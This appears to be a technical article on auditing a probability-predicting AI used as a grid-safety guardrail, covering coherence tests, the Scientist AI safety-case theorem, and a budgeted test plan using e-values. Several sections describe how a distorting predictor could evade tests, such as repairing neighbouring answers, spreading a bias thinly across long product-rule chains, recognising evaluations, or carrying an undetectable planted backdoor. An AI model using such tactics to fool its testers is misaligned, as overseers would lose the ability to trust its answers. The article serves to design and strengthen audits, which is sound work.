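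- Distorting the first release has an expected gain of 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that the tester uses the test on it.
- Waiting has an expected gain of p, because the second release is safe to distort exactly when the test is already used up.

The tester's best choice is p = 1/3, which makes both options worth 1/3 to the developer. Testing each release with probability 1/2 would be worse for the tester, since waiting would then be worth 1/2. But if the developer can't tell whether the first release was tested, equal probabilities reduce the developer's expected gain to 0.

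The tester can take the random seed from a public lottery held after the developer has stopped changing the predictor, so that nobody can know the draw before then. If the developer hosts the predictor, every test question passes through the developer's servers, so a used bundle no longer counts as secret in later rounds. Mixing test questions with ordinary ones makes it harder for the developer to see which updates the tester has covered.

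Drawing test questions in secret doesn't help if they look different from real ones. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that some language models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers would find. Passing random tests is therefore evidence only that the predictor is coherent on questions that look like the tests.

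### Repairing the nearby answers

A distorter can try to remove a conflict by changing the answers around it. In the grid example, keeping the direct answer of 1% takes at least two other changes, such as lowering the fault probability to 0.02 and the no-fault risk to 0.004. Each changed answer also belongs to other relations, where it can create new conflicts. With the earlier review numbers, a fault probability of 0.02 implies that 89% of updates pass the code review, but the predictor had answered 82%, which leaves a log-odds residual of 0.6. Suppose the predictor also gives a 5% chance that the backup controller fails, and a 20% chance of an outage in that case even without a fault. Those answers imply a no-fault risk of at least 1%, which conflicts with the lowered value of 0.4%.

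Each repair moves the conflict one step outward and often spreads it over more relations. The predictor described earlier distorts all conjunctions of up to three statements coherently and answers longer ones honestly. With ten statements, 6,720 relations connect conjunctions of three statements to conjunctions of four, and 2,016 of these split a conjunction that mentions an outage. If only those 2,016 exceed the tolerance, they make up 1% of all the relations, so about 290 random draws would include at least one with 95% probability. Finding a single distorted answer with no repair would take about 59,000 draws at the same probability.

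This gives the distorter a trade-off. An unrepaired answer is hard to find by random sampling but fails as soon as someone tests it. Repairing the answer lets it survive nearby tests but leaves more relations in conflict across the pool.

### Spreading a conflict thinly

A distorter can avoid the trade-off by letting the error grow a little at each step. Suppose an outage would require a chain of 30 events, each with about a 92% chance given the earlier ones, so that the whole chain has a probability of 7.6%. The predictor answers all 30 conditional questions honestly, but it understates the joint probability of the first k events by a further 6.5% for each event.

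A short check uses the product rule on one step, comparing the joint probability of k events with the joint probability of k − 1 events times one conditional answer. Every such check is off by only 6.5%. Over the whole chain, the losses multiply:

0.935^30 = 0.133.

The reported probability of an outage is therefore 7.5 times too low, at 1% instead of 7.6%, and the operator approves the update.

| Steps covered by the check | Questions | Factor by which the reported answer is too low |
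|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 31 | 7.5 |

A tester who allows errors of 10% would pass all 30 short checks. A tolerance set in log-odds would catch the first few steps, where the joint probability is still close to 1 and a loss of 6.5% changes the odds a lot. But the distorter could spread the loss evenly in log-odds, at about 0.09 per step, which is about a quarter of the variation between wordings that Potash measured for Claude Opus 5.5.

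Long checks are also less affected by noise, because the error grows in proportion to the length of the check while the noise grows only with its square root. Suppose each answer varies independently by about 10%, or 0.1 in natural logarithms. A short check combines three answers, with a total noise of 0.17 and an error of 0.07. The 30-step check combines 31 answers, with a total noise of 0.56 and an error of 2.0.

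A tester who has asked all the questions for the 30 short checks can compute the long check without asking more. The signed logarithmic residuals of the short checks add up to the residual of the long check, because the logarithm of each intermediate joint probability is added once and subtracted once. Random sampling rarely produces a complete chain, so the tester has to include long bundles on purpose, especially those that end in an answer someone will act on.

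The tester can also shorten the chain by grouping events. Asking for the probability of events 11 to 20 given events 1 to 10 covers ten steps with one conditional question. If the predictor answers the grouped questions without bias, each of the three checks is off by a factor of 2. To pass the checks, it would have to bias the grouped answers too, and the tester can compare those with the single-event answers.

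If the repair reaches every answer, no coherence test can find the distortion, because some probability distribution produces all the answers. A single change can be enough to do this, since a predictor that is honest except that it treats one false statement as known, for example that an independent audit cleared the software, is perfectly coherent. Only outside evidence, such as outage records or engineers' estimates, can show that it is wrong.

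### The Scientist AI argument

Since tests can't rule out a coherent distorter, any reason to think one is unlikely has to come from how developers train the predictor. Bengio and colleagues make such an argument for Scientist AI, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that neither a randomly initialised network nor the honest posterior that training aims for has coherent goals, so the concern is that the network might pick up a goal during training.

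The argument has three parts:

1. The serious harms it considers need many coordinated errors, such as a guardrail that repeatedly judges the steps of one harmful plan to be safe.
2. Among predictors with the same training loss, very few make errors that fit together in this way.
3. Training gives no signal that favours those few.

Formally, let H be a harmful event that the designers specify. We call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail, instead of withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe. We calculate both log-odds from the honest posterior. For example, if using the predictor raises the chance of a major outage this year from 5% to 20%, the log-odds rise by 1.56, so the predictor is dangerous under any limit below that.

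Next, the predictors are sorted into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss. Two numbers describe the dangerous ones:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network is randomly initialised.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band, at any point in training.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

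P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over bands can't be higher, however training distributes predictors among them. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at initialisation and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

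### The assumptions

The inequality itself needs only a finite C_bad, and that training never produces a type of predictor that had no chance of appearing at initialisation. It would hold even if C_bad were a trillion, but it would then be useless. The safety argument as a whole also needs the following:

- **R_shell is tiny.** Bengio and colleagues argue for this but have not established it for any specific harm.
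- **C_bad is modest.** The main reason to expect this is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after deployment. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that training must not reward the predictor for anticipating such effects either.
- **The honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail.** Many releases that each add a small, acceptable risk could together add too much.
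- **The prior and the data are neutral.** If someone engineered them to favour a harmful outcome, an accurate predictor would inherit the problem.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse by people, groups of interacting predictors, or uncoordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice.

Testing can itself raise C_bad. Suppose a developer trains many predictors and keeps only those that pass a strict coherence test. If one in ten honest predictors passes, but every distorter passes because its bias lies outside the test, distorters will be about ten times as common among the predictors kept, as long as they are still rare. The developer would have to include that factor in the bound.

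### How rare is rare?

Bengio illustrates the rarity claim with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example about a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

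They stress that these numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors tend to be correlated. The predictor that always assumes a clean audit needs only one false belief to get thousands of answers wrong in the same direction. If 1% of predictors had that belief, at least 1% would make all of those errors, however many there were. Counting errors can therefore be misleading, because what matters is how they arise.

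An appendix replaces the independence example with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one component for each question, and the loss fixes the vector's length. If the direction is random, m particular questions out of d account for m/d of the squared length on average, and their share is rarely far from that. For example, if 10,000 of a million questions are critical, their average share is 1%, and the chance of a share of 2% or more is below 10^−849.

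This result requires that the error's direction be close to random and that harm occur only when an unusually large share of the error falls on the critical questions. If an average share is enough to cause harm, the argument gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection can also fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which predictors can vary a lot without changing the loss. A single false belief could be such a direction if the training data rarely contradict it.

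### What testing can say about rarity

Bengio and colleagues propose challenging their claim that R_shell is small by initialising and training many predictors independently, then searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but they add that finding none cannot certify it. Certifying it would take a structural argument or calibrated sampling.

Finding no dangerous predictor among 300 independent training runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of runs produce one. No feasible number of runs could support a figure like 10^−849. Nearly all randomly initialised networks also have a high loss, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a trained predictor ends up. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that can sample at a chosen level of loss.

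A similar experiment could test whether C_bad is small. Researchers can take predictors with matched loss and check whether the dangerous ones differ in quantities that influence training, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss. If they do, training could favor the dangerous ones by accident.

The rarity argument works best when critical questions are a tiny fraction of all questions, but random tests then almost never include one. If 10,000 of a trillion possible questions are critical, a million random draws have only a 1% chance of including any of them. Passing such a test therefore gives almost no evidence about the predictor's answers to the questions that matter for the theorem.

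If a bias must produce many errors to cause harm, a tester can find it more easily by sampling from the right group of questions. Suppose a guardrail must misjudge 5% of the safety questions in a certain kind of dialogue to be dangerous. If each misjudgment leaves a residual above the tolerance, 59 random bundles about such dialogues have a 95% chance of including at least one. This works only if the tester knows which dialogues to sample and the errors are not coherent with each other.

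The theorem gives much less assurance about harms that need only a few errors. In the grid example, an operator could approve a dangerous update because of a single wrong answer. With the same illustrative 1% as in the chatbot example, one predictor in a hundred would make that error. The argument is more relevant to a harm such as a year of outages across many updates, because the predictor would have to understate the risk repeatedly. For a single decision, the operator has to rely on tests of the answers behind it.

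### Objections to the argument

In an interview recorded in April 2026, before the paper came out, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said critics argue that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than in theory, and that AI capabilities are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that a promising approach is worth trying even if it isn't certain to work. He also said that the guarantee covers only harm that an AI causes because of goals nobody intended, not harm by people who misuse it.

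A more specific objection is that human text is full of people who deceive, persuade and pursue plans, so a model trained on it could learn coordinated patterns from it instead of stumbling on them by chance. If so, predictors that behave like a scheming character might be far more common after training than the calculation from random initialisation suggests. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by labelling most text as something that a particular source said, so that the predictor learns to explain deception without imitating it. They also say the loss penalises giving too much weight to a hidden malicious agent. How well the labelling works is an empirical question, and they say several of the assumptions behind it still need validation.

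Another objection is that honest answers can be dangerous. Asked how to cure a disease, an accurate predictor might describe steps that include building a powerful agent with goals of its own. This objection is to the theorem's assumption that the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail should withhold such an answer if it predicts that releasing it would raise the chance of harm, but this depends on how well the designers specified the harm.

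Finally, a predictor might hold information in its internal workings that never appears in its answers or explanations. Researchers call this general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve it. A process hidden in the weights could give coherent explanations in general while changing the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or produce the kind of coordinated errors that are rare according to the theorem. The second possibility again depends on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody has measured.

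## A worked test plan with a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can ask the grid predictor 10,000 separate questions before the operator starts relying on it. Each total-probability check takes five questions, so the budget covers about 2,000 bundles. The tester could start from the following allocation and adjust it after the pilot.

| Part of the test | Bundles | Calls per bundle | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
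| Pilot | 40 | 15 | 600 | 6% |
| Secret random core | 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Decision-relevant bundles | 60 | 25 | 1,500 | 15% |
| Directed search | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Long product-rule chains | 40 | 31 | 1,240 | 12% |
| Retests in new wordings | about 66 | 25 | 1,660 | 17% |

### What each share buys

The random core gets the most calls because it is the only part that can be used to estimate the violation rate. If none of its 600 bundles fails, the rate is below about 0.5%. Doubling the core would halve that bound, but it would take as many extra calls as the whole search and two thirds of the decision-relevant bundles combined. Each bundle concerns a different update so that the 600 draws can be treated as independent.

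The tester asks each of the few decision-relevant bundles in five wordings, because a common shift of 0.3 would flip the grid decision and the wording noise was at least that large in six of the seven models Potash tested. Averaging five wordings reduces a noise of 0.34 to 0.15, and averaging the signed residuals of all 60 bundles reduces it further to 0.02.

The search runs in ten rounds of 40 bundles. The tester plants ten failures in the same run to measure the searcher's hit rate without extra calls, and keeps the predictor's original answers so that a planted failure can't hide a real one. If the searcher finds seven of the ten, the 95% interval for its hit rate is 35% to 93%.

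A chain of 30 events takes 31 calls, as many as six ordinary bundles. Ordinary bundles can't replace it, because a distorter can spread an error across so many events that every short check passes. Forty chains are too few to estimate a rate precisely (the bound would be 7.5%), so the tester should choose chains that end in an answer the operator acts on.

### The pilot

The tester asks 40 bundles in three wordings each to estimate the wording noise, which is needed to set the tolerance. If the estimate is 0.34, the true value probably lies between 0.29 and 0.40. Suppose the tester retests any bundle whose first residual exceeds 0.7, a factor of two in the odds. The table shows how many of the 600 core bundles would exceed 0.7 through noise alone, at four noise levels from Potash's study.

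| Wording noise | Model with that noise | Bundles over 0.7 by chance | Calls to retest them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| 0.34 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 600 |
| 0.50 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 2,400 |
| 0.64 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 164 | 4,100 |

With a noise of 0.34, the retest budget is enough. The core needs 600 calls, and the 20 finalists from the search need 500. Chains are noisier, about 0.56 in the earlier example, so they need a higher tolerance. At a tolerance of 1.15, one or two of the 40 chains would exceed it by chance. Retesting two chains in five wordings each takes 310 calls, which leaves 250 for about ten genuine failures.

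With a noise of 0.50, retesting the core alone would exceed the whole retest budget. The tester could raise the tolerance to 1.0 and accept a less sensitive test, or keep it at 0.7, ask 300 bundles in two wordings instead of 600 in one, and accept a bound of 1%.

The pilot may also show that a large core is unnecessary. If 10 of the 40 bundles have a persistent residual above the tolerance, the violation rate is at least 13% at the usual confidence level. The tester could then cut the core to 100 bundles and use the freed budget to find out what the failures have in common.

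Someone should read all 600 pilot replies. Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run of a coherence study because, in Russian, the letter for one answer option matched the first token of the word for "true", which inverted the answers. The automatic filter missed this, and comparing the same statement across question formats revealed it. A run in that study took 9,360 calls per model, so a similar mistake in the main test would waste nearly the whole budget.

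### Fixing the rules in advance

After the pilot, the tester writes down the pool, the test distribution, the tolerances, the wordings, the rule for reading replies, and the claim that each possible result would support. The pilot bundles don't count toward the core, because the tester used them to choose the tolerance. The developer then stops changing the predictor, and the tester draws the core.

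Dragonevskiy's study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Dragonevskiy planned to close the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model, and every median was 0.024 or less. The median for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0001, but its answers to the same statements in Russian and English differed enough to give a profit above 0.25 on 13% of the statements. The median was still low partly because a very confident model satisfies several of the relations automatically. Dragonevskiy kept the original verdict, labelled the later findings as exploratory, and registered new criteria before each further experiment. For the grid, the tester should register a failure count for each relation instead of a median over all of them.

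### Stopping early

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that paid evaluations often stop early because the money runs out or the provider withdraws the model. The usual formulas assume that the tester fixed the sample size beforehand, so they overstate the evidence if the tester keeps drawing new sets until one passes.

*E-values* avoid this problem. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It can be read as the payout on a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who sees one can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. The tester can also stake the whole payout on the next test, which multiplies the two e-values. The product is still a valid e-value even when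 earlier results determine whether there is a next test.

To show that the violation rate is below 1%, the tester bets against the hypothesis that it is 1% or more. The stake starts at 1 and changes after each random bundle:

- If the bundle passes, multiply by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009.
- If it fails, multiply by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.

These factors compare a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 1%. If the rate is 1%, the average factor is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and it is lower at higher rates. The tester may stop when the stake reaches 20, which takes 332 clean bundles, or 587 bundles if one fails. With no failures, that is only 33 more bundles than the 299 a fixed sample needs.

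*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) extends this to an interval that is valid whenever the tester stops. The tester plays a separate game against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose game has not reached 20. After 600 clean bundles, one reasonable way of betting gives an upper limit of 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for a sample fixed in advance, so fixing the core at 600 is better for this plan. The tester may still stop the core early if the evidence of failure is overwhelming. This doesn't weaken the 0.5% bound, which applies only to a core with no failures.

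### Sequential testing during the search

E-values help most in the directed search, where each result affects what the tester asks next. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test the hypothesis that an AI system performs at or above a chosen threshold on every sizeable group of cases. The auditor may pick any group at each step, as long as the case is drawn at random from that group.

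For the grid, the hypothesis could be that no family of updates has a violation rate above 1%. The tester bets on a rate of 5%, so a failure multiplies the stake by 5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. With three failures among the first 20 bundles, the stake is about 62 times its starting value (125 × 0.96^17), so the tester can reject the hypothesis. The test remains valid if the tester moved between new suppliers and emergency patches as the results came in. It does not cover bundles the tester edited to raise the residual, because those are not random draws from any family.

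The tester can stop early after finding a failure, but has to run all 400 bundles before reporting an empty search. This is because Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the auditor has used the agreed budget, no valid sequential test can do better than chance at showing that the auditor's strategy will fail to find a problem. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed a system that did have a weak group. Those results were correct about the audits, but readers could easily mistake them for claims about the system.

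### Retesting and many comparisons

Every bundle over the tolerance is retested in five new wordings, and only the new residuals count. In the core, a coherent bundle will hardly ever fail the retest. The noise in a five-wording average has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the average residual would have to be 4.6 standard deviations from zero to exceed 0.7 again.

The decision-relevant bundles are harder to test because the tester wants to detect shifts of 0.3, which is only two standard deviations of the average. A tester who flags every bundle whose direct answer is too low by 0.3 or more will flag about 2.4% of coherent bundles. If all 60 bundles are coherent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%.

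The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. Potash used it when comparing seven models in 21 pairs. Here it raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.48, so the test would flag a real shift of 0.3 only about one time in eight.

The tester could instead accept that some reported failures are false and limit their share. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a procedure for this. The tester sorts the K bundles by e-value and finds the largest k for which

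k × (the k-th largest e-value) ≥ K / α,

where α is the accepted rate, and reports the top k. With K = 60 and α = 10%, the right side is 600. If the five largest e-values are 900, 400, 250, 160 and 90, the products are 900, 800, 750, 640 and 450, so the tester reports four failures.

The procedure works under any dependence among the e-values, which matters here because many of the 60 bundles share the answer P(outage | approve). The standard version uses p-values and requires assumptions about that dependence. But p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold, as Wang and Ramdas acknowledge. E-values are therefore most useful when the tester keeps adding wordings to the bundles that look suspicious. Each new wording multiplies a bundle's e-value by a factor that depends on the new residual. For a true shift of 0.3 with a noise of 0.34, the e-value typically takes about 16 wordings,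 or 80 calls, to reach 600. The budget allows this for only a few bundles.

### What the plan costs

Potash reports the cost of 1,590 short prompts for each model. The last column scales these figures to 10,000 calls.

| Model | 1,590 prompts | 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4 | $25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $15 | $91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $18 | $111 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $53 | $333 |
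| GLM 5.3 | $54 | $337 |
| Grok 4.7 | $70 | $443 |

The first three prices include a 50% discount for sending prompts in batches and waiting for the results. The core can be run in batches, but a search that waits for each result would not get the discount, so its 2,000 calls to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $44 instead of $22. Long review logs or more reasoning would raise all these figures. Potash ran Grok at its low reasoning setting because the medium one would have cost about $94, but a tester should use the setting that the operator will use.

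Andrews and Sarkar made 365,100 calls, about 36 times as many as this plan, and 345,500 of them went to one model. To save money, they asked the other 14 models each question once instead of five times. About 1.2% of the requests to the main model needed a retry, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. At that rate, this plan would need about 120 retries.

Preparing the questions costs more than asking them, and most of that cost is people's time. Potash spent about $51 on language models to write and check 849 claims. If an engineer needs three minutes to check the links in each bundle, checking the 700 bundles in the core, the decision-relevant group and the chains takes 35 hours.

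### If three random bundles fail

Suppose three of the 600 core bundles still fail after retesting. The estimated violation rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the tester can't claim that the rate is below 1%. If the operator reviews 200 updates a year and those updates resemble the pool, about one a year, and possibly three, would have an answer that fails such a check.

If any of the three has a false link, the tester should drop it from the count. Passing bundles can also contain false links, so the tester should check a random 50 of them and reduce the 600 by the percentage that do.

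A pattern in the three failures could be due to chance, but it is a reason to draw new bundles that test it. Suppose two of the three involve new suppliers, who make up 10% of the pool. If failures had nothing to do with whether a supplier is new, the chance of at least two out of three would be only 2.8%. But if the tester looked at 20 unrelated features that are equally common, the chance that at least one would show such a pattern is 43%. If the tester then draws 59 new bundles about new suppliers, which takes 295 calls, and all are clean, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate for new suppliers is below 5%. These calls can come from the search budget if the tester runs the core first.

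If a failed bundle contains an answer that could move an outage risk across 5% under the engineers' ranges, the operator should stop relying on the predictor for that kind of update until someone has found the cause. If the developer retrains the predictor to fix the three failures, the old core no longer provides evidence about the new version, and a fresh one takes another 3,000 calls.

### If nothing fails

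If no core bundle fails, the tester may assert this sentence:

"We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of bundles drawn from pool G under test distribution D would fail our two-stage test, at a tolerance of 0.7 in log-odds, when we ask version V of the predictor each question in a separate session."

The qualifier "would fail our two-stage test" is needed because the first stage uses a single wording, so noise can hide a failure there. With noise of 0.34, the test detects a persistent residual of 1.4 about 98% of the time and one of 1.0 about 79% of the time. The bound for residuals of 1.0 or more is therefore 0.6% instead of 0.5%.

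The other parts of the test need their own sentences. The one for the search might be "We searched 400 bundles and found seven of ten planted failures and no others," and the one for the chains might be "None of the 40 chains we chose had a persistent residual above 1.15." Neither sentence gives a rate, and the tester can't add these bundles to the 600 to get a tighter bound.

### What the report has to state

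Other people can judge the result only if the report contains the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Version, date, reasoning setting and any standing instructions |
| Pool | Number of bundles, relations included, who wrote the questions, who checked the links and how many were false |
| Test distribution | The probability of drawing each kind of bundle, and how and when the tester drew them |
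| Tolerance | The value for each part, the noise measured in the pilot, and the limits for clipping extreme answers |
| Calls | Planned and actual calls for each part, retries, unreadable replies and discarded runs |
| Results | Failures for each relation before and after retesting, and the correction for many comparisons |
| Searcher | Method, budget, kinds of planted failure and how many it found |
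| Changes | Every departure from the written plan, with later findings labelled as exploratory |
| Untested | Kinds of question, context and use that the pool left out |

The results should also show how extreme the answers were, because a predictor that is always certain can look coherent for the wrong reason. Dragonevskiy measures extremeness as 1 − H(p) / H(0.5), where H is the entropy of an answer. This measure is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for an answer of 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on most items, including ones whose answers it had no way of knowing.

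For the grid, the untested entry might list emergency patches written after the pool was closed, review logs longer than those in the pool, and questions with more than three conditions. It should also note that 10,000 calls can cover at most about 1 in 350,000 of the conjunctions of 20 statements.
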